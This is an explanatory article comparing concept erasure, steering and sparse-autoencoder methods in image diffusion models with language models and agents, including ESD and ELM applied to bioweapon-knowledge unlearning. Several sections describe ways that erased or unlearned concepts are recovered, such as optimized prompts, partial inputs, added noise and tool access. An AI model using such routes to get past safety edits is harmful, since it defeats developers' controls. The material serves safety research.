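# What text-to-image models teach about transferring interpretability-based control to language agents

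## How image generators and language agents work, and how researchers intervene in them

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a language agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling software tools and reading their output. All of them are neural networks, which are large numerical functions whose parameters, called weights, come from training on data. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks, both in their weights and in their activations, the intermediate vectors they compute between input and output.

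Researchers also use interpretability to control models. If they can find where a model represents a concept, such as an artist's style or nudity, they can try to suppress it there instead of filtering the output. Much of this work concerns image generators. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists 26 representative methods for concept erasure, which means changing a model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. How much of this work helps with language agents depends partly on how similar the underlying models are.

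### One prompt through a latent diffusion model

Kim and Qi's survey centres on Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models with a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder. These models follow the latent diffusion design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens and returns one vector for each. Together these vectors form the conditioning embedding, *c*. Stable Diffusion typically takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching images and text similar vectors.

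The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. At a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Rombach and colleagues wanted the part of the model that needs the most computation to work on this small grid, because most of the information in a digital image is detail that people don't perceive.

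The denoising network does the actual generating. To train it, developers take the latent of a training image, mix in random noise ε at a random level *t*, and adjust the weights θ so that the network predicts the noise from the noisy latent *z*ₜ, the level and the conditioning embedding:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2$$

Generation reverses this process, starting from a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats 25 to 1,000 times in the models Rombach and colleagues surveyed. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture in a single pass.

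The prompt enters through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

Here φ(*z*ₜ) is the network's current representation of the image, with one vector per patch, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Each patch of the harbour picture yields a query, and each prompt token yields a key and a value. For each patch, the layer scores every token by how well its key matches the patch's query, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives the patch the weighted mix of token values. In this design, everything the denoising network gets from the prompt passes through *W*_K and *W*_V, so those two matrices are an obvious place to intervene. The text encoder runs only once, so the conditioning embedding stays the same while the network revises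 the whole picture at every step. A change to the embedding therefore acts on every patch at every step.

Most image generators of this kind also use classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without a condition, by swapping the condition for an empty placeholder ∅ at random during training. At each generation step the sampler then runs the network both ways and combines the predictions:

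$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

With α = 1 + *w* the same rule becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

which is easier to read: start from the prediction without the prompt and move α times the distance towards the prediction with it. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At α = 1 the result is 0.5, the ordinary prediction. At α = 3 it is 1.1. At α = −1 it is −0.1, and the sampler moves away from what the prompt describes. (Some erasure training builds its target from this reversed form.) Stronger guidance buys quality at the cost of variety among the images. *Generative Models* (2026) names GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the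 models that adopted the technique.

Later image models keep this outline but change parts that matter for intervention. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and tripled the size of the denoising network. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in 2024 without a technical report. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction from the source code, reports that FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers. It puts text tokens and image tokens into one sequence and lets each attend to the other, so the text representation also changes as it passes through the network. An edit to Stable Diffusion's cross-attention matrices therefore has no exact counterpart in FLUX.1. Interventions can be hard to transfer even between image generators, and Kim and Qi make the same point about methods that fine-tune the denoising network.

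### The same prompt through a language model

A language model has no separate text encoder and no latent picture to revise. It assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens by multiplying the probability of each token given all those before it, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = P(t_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

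Given the harbour prompt, the model might go on to describe the scene in words. Each token of the prompt first becomes a vector. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\!\left(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\right), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l\!\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

The index *i* marks the position in the text and *l* the layer. The attention term brings in information from the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward term (FFN) processes the result at that position alone. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The name and the viewpoint owe much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a shared channel that layers read from and add to. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless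 a later layer cancels it. This additive structure makes steering look natural in a language model, since adding a vector to the stream is the same operation that every layer performs.

At the top of the stack a final matrix, *W*_U, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this step as

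$$p(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{LN}(x_i^L)\bigr)$$

where LN is a normalization and *L* the last layer. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of scale: it has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. Because attention looks only backward, the last position is the only one with access to the whole text so far.

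Because attention only looks backward, activations at the prompt's positions also stay fixed as the answer grows, and every later token can draw on them. They are the closest thing a language model has to a conditioning embedding. But the model's own output conditions later tokens too. Once the model has written "the last yellow light", those words influence everything after them, and ordinary sampling never revises them, whereas a diffusion model can still repaint a patch of sky at a later step.

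### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The pattern goes back at least to *ReAct* (2022), which interleaved written reasoning with actions such as queries to Wikipedia.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either writes a final answer, which ends the loop, or requests a tool call. The harness carries out any call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Suppose the user wants the Van Gogh harbour saved as an image file. The model might write a drawing script and request a tool call to run it. If the script fails, the harness adds the error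 message to the prompt, and the model can write a corrected script.

Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the context keeps growing, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Models accept only a limited number of tokens at once. When Codex nears its limit, it compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarize its history, then continues from the summary and the five most recently accessed files. Agents may also keep notes in files outside the context and reload them later.

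The agent loop affects control in two ways. First, text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as a web page, a log or the contents of a file, enters the context and influences the next action. Second, the model's output can be an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message, with consequences that later output can't undo. A basic image generator doesn't take in such text or perform such actions.

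### Image generators that write in sequence, and language models that denoise

The pairing of images with diffusion and text with autoregressive generation, which produces output one piece after another, was never exact and has become looser. OpenAI (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation, in a safety addendum, as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model. *OmniGen-AR* (2026) presents another autoregressive image generator.

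Some language models also borrow diffusion from image generators. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training a language model to fill in blanks. The procedure draws a masking ratio between 0 and 1 at random, hides each token with that probability and trains the model to predict all the hidden ones. Such a model can generate text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several passes. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

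Most evidence on concept erasure still comes from diffusion models with a separate text encoder, and most language agents still run on autoregressive models. But a finding about Stable Diffusion may depend on the model's fixed conditioning embedding, on its repeated revision of the whole output, or on neither. Knowing which is a better guide to where the finding will hold than knowing whether a model produces images.

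### Editing weights, steering activations, filtering features

Editing weights changes the model itself. Developers can fine-tune, which means training the model further on an objective that penalizes the unwanted concept, or they can compute the change directly. Kim and Qi give the general form of the direct method as

$$\min_W \lVert W c_{\text{erase}} - W_0\, c_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

where *W*₀ is an original matrix, usually one of the cross-attention matrices *W*_K and *W*_V, and *W* its replacement. If the concept to erase is "Van Gogh" and the target is "artist", the new matrix gives "Van Gogh" roughly the key or value that the old one gave "artist". Extra terms hold the treatment of other prompts steady. The change travels with the weights, so anyone who runs the edited model gets it.

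Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. In its simplest form it adds a vector *v*, chosen to represent a concept, to an activation *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The researcher chooses which layers and token positions to change in a language model, or which layers, denoising steps and regions of the picture to change in an image model. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) built a tool that lets a user paint a mask on the image and add a vector only there. When they added the same vector to the runs with and without the prompt, the effects inhibited each other. The formula above would suggest this, because guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions, and a shift common to both drops out of that difference. They had to add the vector in one run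 and subtract it in the other. This problem does not arise in an ordinary language model, which makes only one prediction per token.

Filtering features needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has a direction in the model's activation space and an activation strength. Researchers want such a dictionary because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define the TopK version for an activation *x* as

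$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

and train it to minimize the reconstruction error

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder scores every feature, TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. The vector *b*_pre is a learned offset. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the scores instead of using TopK, which also shrank all the scores towards zero. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, a later variant that applies the limit across a whole batch of activations, so one activation may use more features than another.

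This toy example, with invented labels, illustrates the arithmetic. The activation is *x* = (4, 3, 0.5), there are four features, *k* = 2, and the offset is zero. The encoder scores each feature by its dot product with *x*.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "harbour" | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, "Van Gogh style" | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, "dusk" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
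| 4, "thick brushwork" | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without the edit, the decoder returns (4, 3, 0), losing the 0.5 in the last place, for a squared error of 0.25. With feature 2 set to zero, it returns (4, 0, 0). The result lacks the style, as intended, but it also unintentionally lacks the small "dusk" component. A researcher can keep that component by adding the reconstruction error back, which gives (4, 0, 0.5), or, equivalently, by subtracting 3 × (0, 1, 0) from the original activation. The filter is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on the input. It subtracts as much of the feature as the encoder detects, and nothing where the feature is inactive.

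The toy example also shows how a filter can miss part of what it is meant to remove. With *k* = 3, "thick brushwork" would also have been kept. Its direction overlaps with that of the style feature, so the decoded vector would still have 0.84 in its second position after the edit.

In real models the reconstruction error is substantial. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Feature labels can also be inaccurate, because people or other models assign them after looking at examples. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" still received a high score.

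Researchers can apply SAEs almost anywhere in a network. Gao and colleagues applied them to the residual stream of a language model, and Surkov and colleagues to the updates that four blocks of an image generator add to its residual stream. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) applies them to the text encoder.

### What could transfer

The question of transfer can be about a method, an empirical finding or a way of testing, and the answer may differ for each. Surkov and colleagues' study includes an example of each, although the transfer there was from language to images.

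Researchers adapted the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a technique developed for language models, to SDXL Turbo, a fast descendant of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They collected activations from 1.5 million prompts, or 384 million vectors per block, and used one dictionary for all positions in the image. Switching features on and off changed the images in recognizable ways, but this does not establish how reliable those effects are.

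The dictionaries, trained only on one-step generation, still reconstructed activations well across the roughly 20 steps of the ordinary SDXL model, and mostly the same features stayed active from one step to the next. This finding concerns one family of image generators. A plausible reason for the stability is that all the steps work on the same picture, under the same conditioning embedding. Token 10 and token 500 of an agent's transcript share much less than that, so researchers would need to measure stability in a language agent separately before claiming it.

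Their test may transfer to language agents more readily than their finding. They generated pairs of images from the same starting noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny. Then they moved selected features from one run into the other and measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how far it had drifted from the original image. On this test, SAE features allowed finer-grained edits than single neurons or a simple form of steering did. Only the two measurements are specific to images. A version for text would need paired prompts, a measure of whether the intended change appeared, and a measure of what else changed. For an agent, that last measure would have to cover tool calls as well as prose.

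## Three views on how much carries over

Researchers seldom take a general position on whether control methods for image generators will work on language agents. Most publish a method or a test for one kind of model and say in a sentence or two where the idea came from. But their papers suggest three views. The first is that the methods carry over. The second is that findings and tests carry over better than tools do. The third is that little carries over, because agents generate output so differently and pose such different dangers.

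The three views do not correspond to separate groups of researchers. David Bau of Northeastern University, for example, co-authored three papers that bear on the question. Surkov and colleagues' study applied a language-model tool to image models, another paper applied an erasure idea from image models to language models, and a third showed how erased image concepts can return.

### Methods carry over

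The case for shared methods starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad c_i = \text{emb}(C_i)$$

Here *h* is an activation, and each concept *C*ᵢ contributes one vector to it. If a model represents the harbour picture as "harbour" plus "dusk" plus "Van Gogh style", subtracting the last vector leaves the other two. This should hold whether the model then produces pixels or words. The same paper notes that much interpretability work assumes the hypothesis, often implicitly.

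The clearest declared holders of this view work at Apple. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, call their steering method "modality-agnostic". They show that eight earlier steering methods all apply some version of the same simple map to an activation *a*:

$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta$$

Most of the eight fix ω at 1 and add a constant, but Rodríguez and colleagues fit both ω and β. They record a neuron's activations on two sets of inputs, such as toxic and harmless sentences, sort each set, and choose the ω and β that bring the first set as close as possible to the second. Suppose the neuron gives 1, 2 and 3 on toxic sentences and 2, 4 and 6 on harmless ones. Adding the difference in means, which is 2, gives 3, 4 and 5, which has the right average but too narrow a spread. Setting ω = 2 and β = 0 gives an exact match.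 A strength setting between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of the change is applied to each activation.

Matching the spread is meant to keep activations within the range that occurred in training, since values outside it can make the model malfunction. The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the model produces text or images. Rodríguez and colleagues used the method to reduce toxicity and increase truthfulness in language models, and to adjust style and suppress concepts in image generators. But they fitted the map to activations averaged over a whole text, so their results provide little evidence about whether an effect lasts through a long agent run.

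Another argument is based on guidance. A researcher can run a language model under two conditions, as with a diffusion model, and use the difference between the predictions. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues did this in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) to make a model write about bioweapons less like an expert and more like a novice. They cite classifier-free guidance and earlier work on erasing concepts from image models as their inspiration.

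Surkov and colleagues went in the other direction, importing "methods from a toolbox originally developed for language models". They trained SAEs on the four of SDXL Turbo's eleven cross-attention blocks that most affected the image, which helped them work out what those blocks do. One seems to settle the composition, another adds detail, and a third handles colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth remains unclear. They also trained an SAE that could be used to change images from a fast version of FLUX, which has a different architecture. This is good evidence for the view, because they used the tool to learn about a kind of model it was not designed for.

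The evidence is weaker for erasure. Of the nine kinds of edit in the paired-prompt test, deleting an object was the only one where SAE features did not beat both single neurons and simple steering. A common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture. Simple steering was also highly effective overall, so the results may owe less to the SAE than to the model's own representations.

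The borrowing has continued. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses SAEs to erase concepts from diffusion models. *SHIFT* (2026) builds on language-model steering to steer image generators, but it adapts the method to transformer blocks with separate text and image streams, and it keeps a separate adjustment for each text token instead of a single pooled direction. An idea can evidently carry over even when much of the implementation does not. Published work probably also makes this view look stronger than it is, since a tool that failed on a new kind of model is less likely to become a paper.

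### Findings and tests carry over better than tools

No group declares this view. It is an inference from similar results in work on images and work on language.

One such result is that a model can stop producing a concept without losing it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish methods that steer an image generator away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to produce the concept, and they recovered supposedly erased concepts in several ways. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe much the same thing in language models, where unlearning by fine-tuning typically masks a capability and leaves the underlying patterns largely untouched. (Unlearning is the usual name for attempts to remove knowledge or abilities from a trained model.)

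The resemblance has a plausible explanation that would apply to both architectures. If training rewards a model only for not producing something in response to certain prompts, any change that stops the output is enough, and diverting the model from what it has learned may take a smaller change than destroying that knowledge.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, apply one framework to images and text. They distinguish removing the influence of particular training data from suppressing outputs. "Removal" here is narrower than in work on concept erasure, where it usually means that the model can no longer produce the concept from what it has stored. The paper's examples include pictures of Spiderman and instructions for synthesizing a toxic molecule. In both cases, they argue, the data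 still influences the model after its outputs are suppressed, and the model may still produce the output after the data is removed.

The tests look portable too, since none of them depends on cross-attention. Lu and colleagues search for an input that brings the erased concept back, ask the edited model to fill in a masked part of a picture, give it a half-finished image from the original model, and add noise while it generates. For a language model, the counterparts might be an optimized prompt, a passage with a gap, a few opening sentences from the original model, and repeated sampling with more randomness.

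Another shared result concerns SAEs. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that SAE features detect objects in an image generator well, but using them to remove those objects often damages the picture. They call this "analogous" to a limitation already known in language models. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related conceptual point that a model need not have a consistent direction for changing a concept, even if a simple classifier can separate the concept's values. For example, a classifier can detect horses using only a boundary between activations with and without a horse, but removing the horse requires a change that works in any scene.

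In the SAE case, researchers found the problem in language models first, so the image work confirmed that it is general but gave language researchers no early warning.

Similar results can also have different causes. Lu and colleagues attribute avoidance partly to the guidance that pulls an image towards its prompt. Ordinary language models have no separate mechanism like this, so the finding could carry over to them without the explanation or any remedy based on it.

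### Differences in generation and in threats block most transfer

Some of the evidence for this view comes from image generators that produce their output in sequence. *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying a diffusion erasure method directly to such a model degraded the images without fully erasing the concept. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direct translation "proves ineffective in practice", and that language-model methods do not transfer naively to these generators either. Since the output in both studies is still a picture, the difference between pictures and text cannot explain why the diffusion method failed. However, both groups then adapted the diffusion objective and reported success, so their results are evidence against copying a method unchanged but little evidence against transfer itself.

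The argument from threats is more fundamental. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A capability is therefore likely to be spread through a model's parameters, and a dangerous one can arise from pieces that are harmless separately. For example, a model that has unlearned a security exploit might rebuild it from basic programming concepts, and one that has unlearned a route to a dangerous chemical might find another that starts from different materials.

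Removing the underlying knowledge as well would take away the programming and chemistry that legitimate users need. It could also make the model less safe, because a model that no longer understands a vulnerability may fail to recognize or avoid it. Testing is difficult because a model that fails to reproduce a particular text may still be able to reach the same result another way. Barez and colleagues consider unlearning most viable for privacy, where the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data.

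They do not discuss image generators, so the following contrast with images is an inference. Nudity or Van Gogh's style is visible in the finished picture, so a classifier can look for it. A cyberattack by an agent may consist of many steps that each look like ordinary system administration, so there may be no single concept to erase.

Image generators also combine harmless parts, so the contrast is less clear. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something very like him. To prevent this, a developer might have to remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The difference may be one of degree, although an agent that can write and run code surely has more routes to a harmful result.

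People who think methods carry over could reply by citing *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), which accepts that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, and tries to separate the two by studying the geometry of benign activations near the boundary. If that worked on whole capabilities as well as on topics, it would considerably weaken Barez and colleagues' argument.

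Agents add the problem that a model's weights are only one source of information. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, define how recoverable a piece of knowledge is from an agent 𝒜 as

$$\text{Rec}_f(\mathcal{A}) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}}(x; c, \alpha))\bigr]$$

The agent receives a question *x* about the target knowledge under a condition *c*, such as access to memory or tools, and a strategy α for prompting it or using those tools. τ is the record of everything the agent does, and *S*_f measures how much of the target that record reveals. The supremum, sup, takes the worst case, so if the average score is 0.05 when the model answers alone, 0.1 with memory and 0.8 with a search tool, the agent's score is 0.8. Editing the weights may lower the score when the model answers alone without changing the score with a search tool.

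In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to tools can undo much of the effect of unlearning. On a test about copyrighted books, unlearning cut a model's score from 37.9 to 9.7, and access to tools raised it to 29.8. How much this matters depends on the threat. Their adversary deploys the model and chooses its tools, and could often look up the information without the model. Chen and colleagues also reduced the leakage by training the model not to seek the target information through tools, so changing the weights still helps.

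The distinction between suppression and removal also applies to agents. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that revoking an agent's permission to use a tool can block its use without removing the agent's ability to use it. Even someone who expects little else to carry over from image models could accept that this distinction does.

### Where the views part

Stable Diffusion differs from a chatbot in both its medium and the way it generates output. Image generators that work sequentially and language models that work by denoising help separate the effects of these two differences. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), for example, tests SAE steering on denoising language models. If a method works on both kinds of denoising model but neither kind of sequential model, the way of generating is the likely cause. If it works on both kinds of image generator but neither kind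 of language model, the medium is the likely cause.

The table lists the disputed questions. A method that works in both image and language models supports the view that methods carry over, while one that fails in the same way in both supports the view that findings carry over.

| Question | Observation in favour of transfer | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Can one erasure objective serve both images and text? | The objective erases a concept from a language model after small changes, and the model still writes well. | It damages the text before the concept disappears, or works only after extensive redesign. |
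| Does a concept have a location that researchers can edit? | In both kinds of model, edits at the layers picked out by causal tests beat equally large edits elsewhere. | In language models, edits elsewhere work as well, or the best location changes with the task. |
| Does suppressing a concept remove it? | Matched recovery tests rank similar erasure methods in the same order for images and text. | Methods that resist recovery in image generators fail in language models, or the reverse. |
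| Do SAEs on an image generator's text embeddings tell us about language models? | Similar features in a language model have similar effects on what it writes. | The effects depend on an embedding that stays fixed throughout generation. |
| Does detecting a concept make it possible to control it? | The features that detect a concept best also change it with few side effects, in both kinds of model. | Good detectors steer well in one kind of model and badly in the other. |
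| Does an intervention last over a long output? | Its effect is about as strong after thousands of tokens and many tool results as at the start. | The effect fades, builds up until the text breaks down, or disappears when new text enters the context. |
| Do the threats match? | Suppressing a concept also stops an agent with tools and memory from completing the harmful task. | The model fails direct questions, but the agent completes the task from harmless steps or outside information. |

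## Moving one erasure method from images to text and back

Researchers have used one erasure objective in three settings, which gives fairly direct evidence on whether images and text can share an objective. It was first used in image diffusion models, then in language models. Other groups then brought it back to images, in generators that produce a picture one token at a time. Applying the objective unchanged ruined these generators' pictures, and the repairs help explain what it depends on.

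### Reversing guidance in a diffusion model

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) as an alternative to retraining. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 GPU-hours, but the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. ESD needs only a short description of the concept and no images.

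The derivation starts from a wish: an image should become less probable the more strongly the model itself associates it with the concept *c*.

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P(x)}{P(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

*P*(*x*) is the original model's distribution over images, *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that image *x* is an example of the concept, and η sets the strength. Suppose the model gives one harbour picture a 90% chance of being a Van Gogh and another a 10% chance. At η = 1, the first picture's probability relative to the second's falls to one ninth of what it was.

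Nobody has to build a classifier for this, because Bayes' rule gives *P*(*c* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *c*) *P*(*c*) / *P*(*x*). After substituting that and taking logarithms, *P*(*c*) is just a constant:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \log P(x) - \eta\,\bigl[\log P(x \mid c) - \log P(x)\bigr] + \text{const}$$

A diffusion model does not output log *P*(*x*). But the noise it predicts is proportional to the gradient of that quantity, with the sign reversed, so the same relation gives a target for the noise prediction:

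$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(x_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here ε* is the original model's prediction, *x*ₜ a half-finished image and ∅ the empty prompt. This is classifier-free guidance with α = −η.

Training uses two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student. For each update, the student partly denoises an image using the concept's prompt. The teacher then predicts the noise in that same partly denoised image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The update moves the student's prediction for the concept's prompt towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates, each on one image.

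The derivation would make the concept rarer everywhere, but the training only changes what the model predicts when given the concept's prompt. How far the effect spreads depends on which weights the researchers train. If they train only the cross-attention layers, Van Gogh's style disappears mainly when the prompt names him. If they train the other layers, some of his style also disappears from images in other artists' styles. They recommend training the other layers to erase nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

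### An expert and a novice in place of two prompts

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the method with which Gandikota and colleagues made a language model write about bioweapons less like an expert, takes over this reasoning. It treats the opening of a text as a class label. One prefix, *c*₋, tells the model that a specialist in bioweapons wrote what follows. The other, *c*₊, names a novice with no knowledge of the subject. The target for the next token *x*ₜ, given the earlier text *x*₍<ₜ₎, is

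$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.4 without a prefix, 0.6 after the expert prefix and 0.1 after the novice prefix. For a vaguer word, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. At η = 1, the technical term's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.1/0.6, or about 0.07, and the vaguer word's becomes 0.2 × 0.3/0.1, or 0.6. The technical term goes from twice as likely as the vaguer word to one-ninth as likely.

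In logarithms, the connection with ESD is plain:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \eta\,\bigl[\log P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t}) - \log P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})\bigr] + \text{const}$$

Both methods start from the model's ordinary prediction and subtract a multiple of the difference between a prediction with the concept and one without it. ESD uses the empty-prompt prediction as both the starting point and the prediction without the concept. ELM starts from the prediction with no prefix and compares predictions made with an expert prefix and a novice prefix. If the novice prefix were empty, the two formulas would have the same form. The novice prefix is presumably a better comparison than an empty one, because the expert and novice prefixes both mention bioweapons, so the difference between them reflects expertise more than topic.

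The training needed more changes than the formula did. ESD makes its own training images from the concept's name, whereas Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages on the biological topic, each up to 700 characters long. The original model processes each passage with the expert prefix, with the novice prefix and with no prefix, which gives a target distribution at every token. The student learns to match these targets through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, in a few early layers. A second loss term keeps its predictions on other texts from changing much. For smaller models, a third term trains the student on continuations sampled from the target distribution to keep its answers fluent.

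The main test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, measures how much the edit harms the model's other knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 29.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 | 33.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
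| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 33.1 | 80.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 | 33.7 | 77.7 | 75.2 |

These drops are large and the side effects modest, and the method also worked on models with four to ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On Zephyr-7B, though, an older method called RMU did about as well on both tests. RMU pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random vector, and the edited model scored 30.5 on the biology questions and 57.5 on MMLU. ELM produced more fluent text on Zephyr-7B. Its perplexity under a separate language model, where lower means more predictable text, was 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU and 6.0 for the unedited model.

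The edited model can write fluent text that makes little sense. When Gandikota and colleagues asked it about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, it drifted into computer viruses and video games. The tests also cover only multiple-choice questions and short answers, not the long runs of a language agent. Further training on the same passages restored some of the model's biology knowledge.

Ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, indicate how much the borrowed objective contributes. Replacing the expert–novice target with random numbers left biology accuracy at 57.9, so the contrast clearly matters there. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the random target erased nearly as much as the real one, leaving accuracy at 28.7 rather than 27.2. Without the term that preserves the model's behavior on other texts, MMLU fell to 23.6, no better than guessing. The contrast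 does erase knowledge, but most of the selectivity seems to come from the preservation term, which the basic form of ESD doesn't have.

The strengths also differ greatly, with a default of η = 1 in ESD and η = 500 in ELM's experiments. If the formula is taken literally, at η = 500 a difference of 0.02 between two tokens' expert–novice log-ratios changes their relative odds by a factor of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000. The ordinary prediction then has little effect, which may be one reason smaller models needed separate training for fluency. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B did about as well without it.

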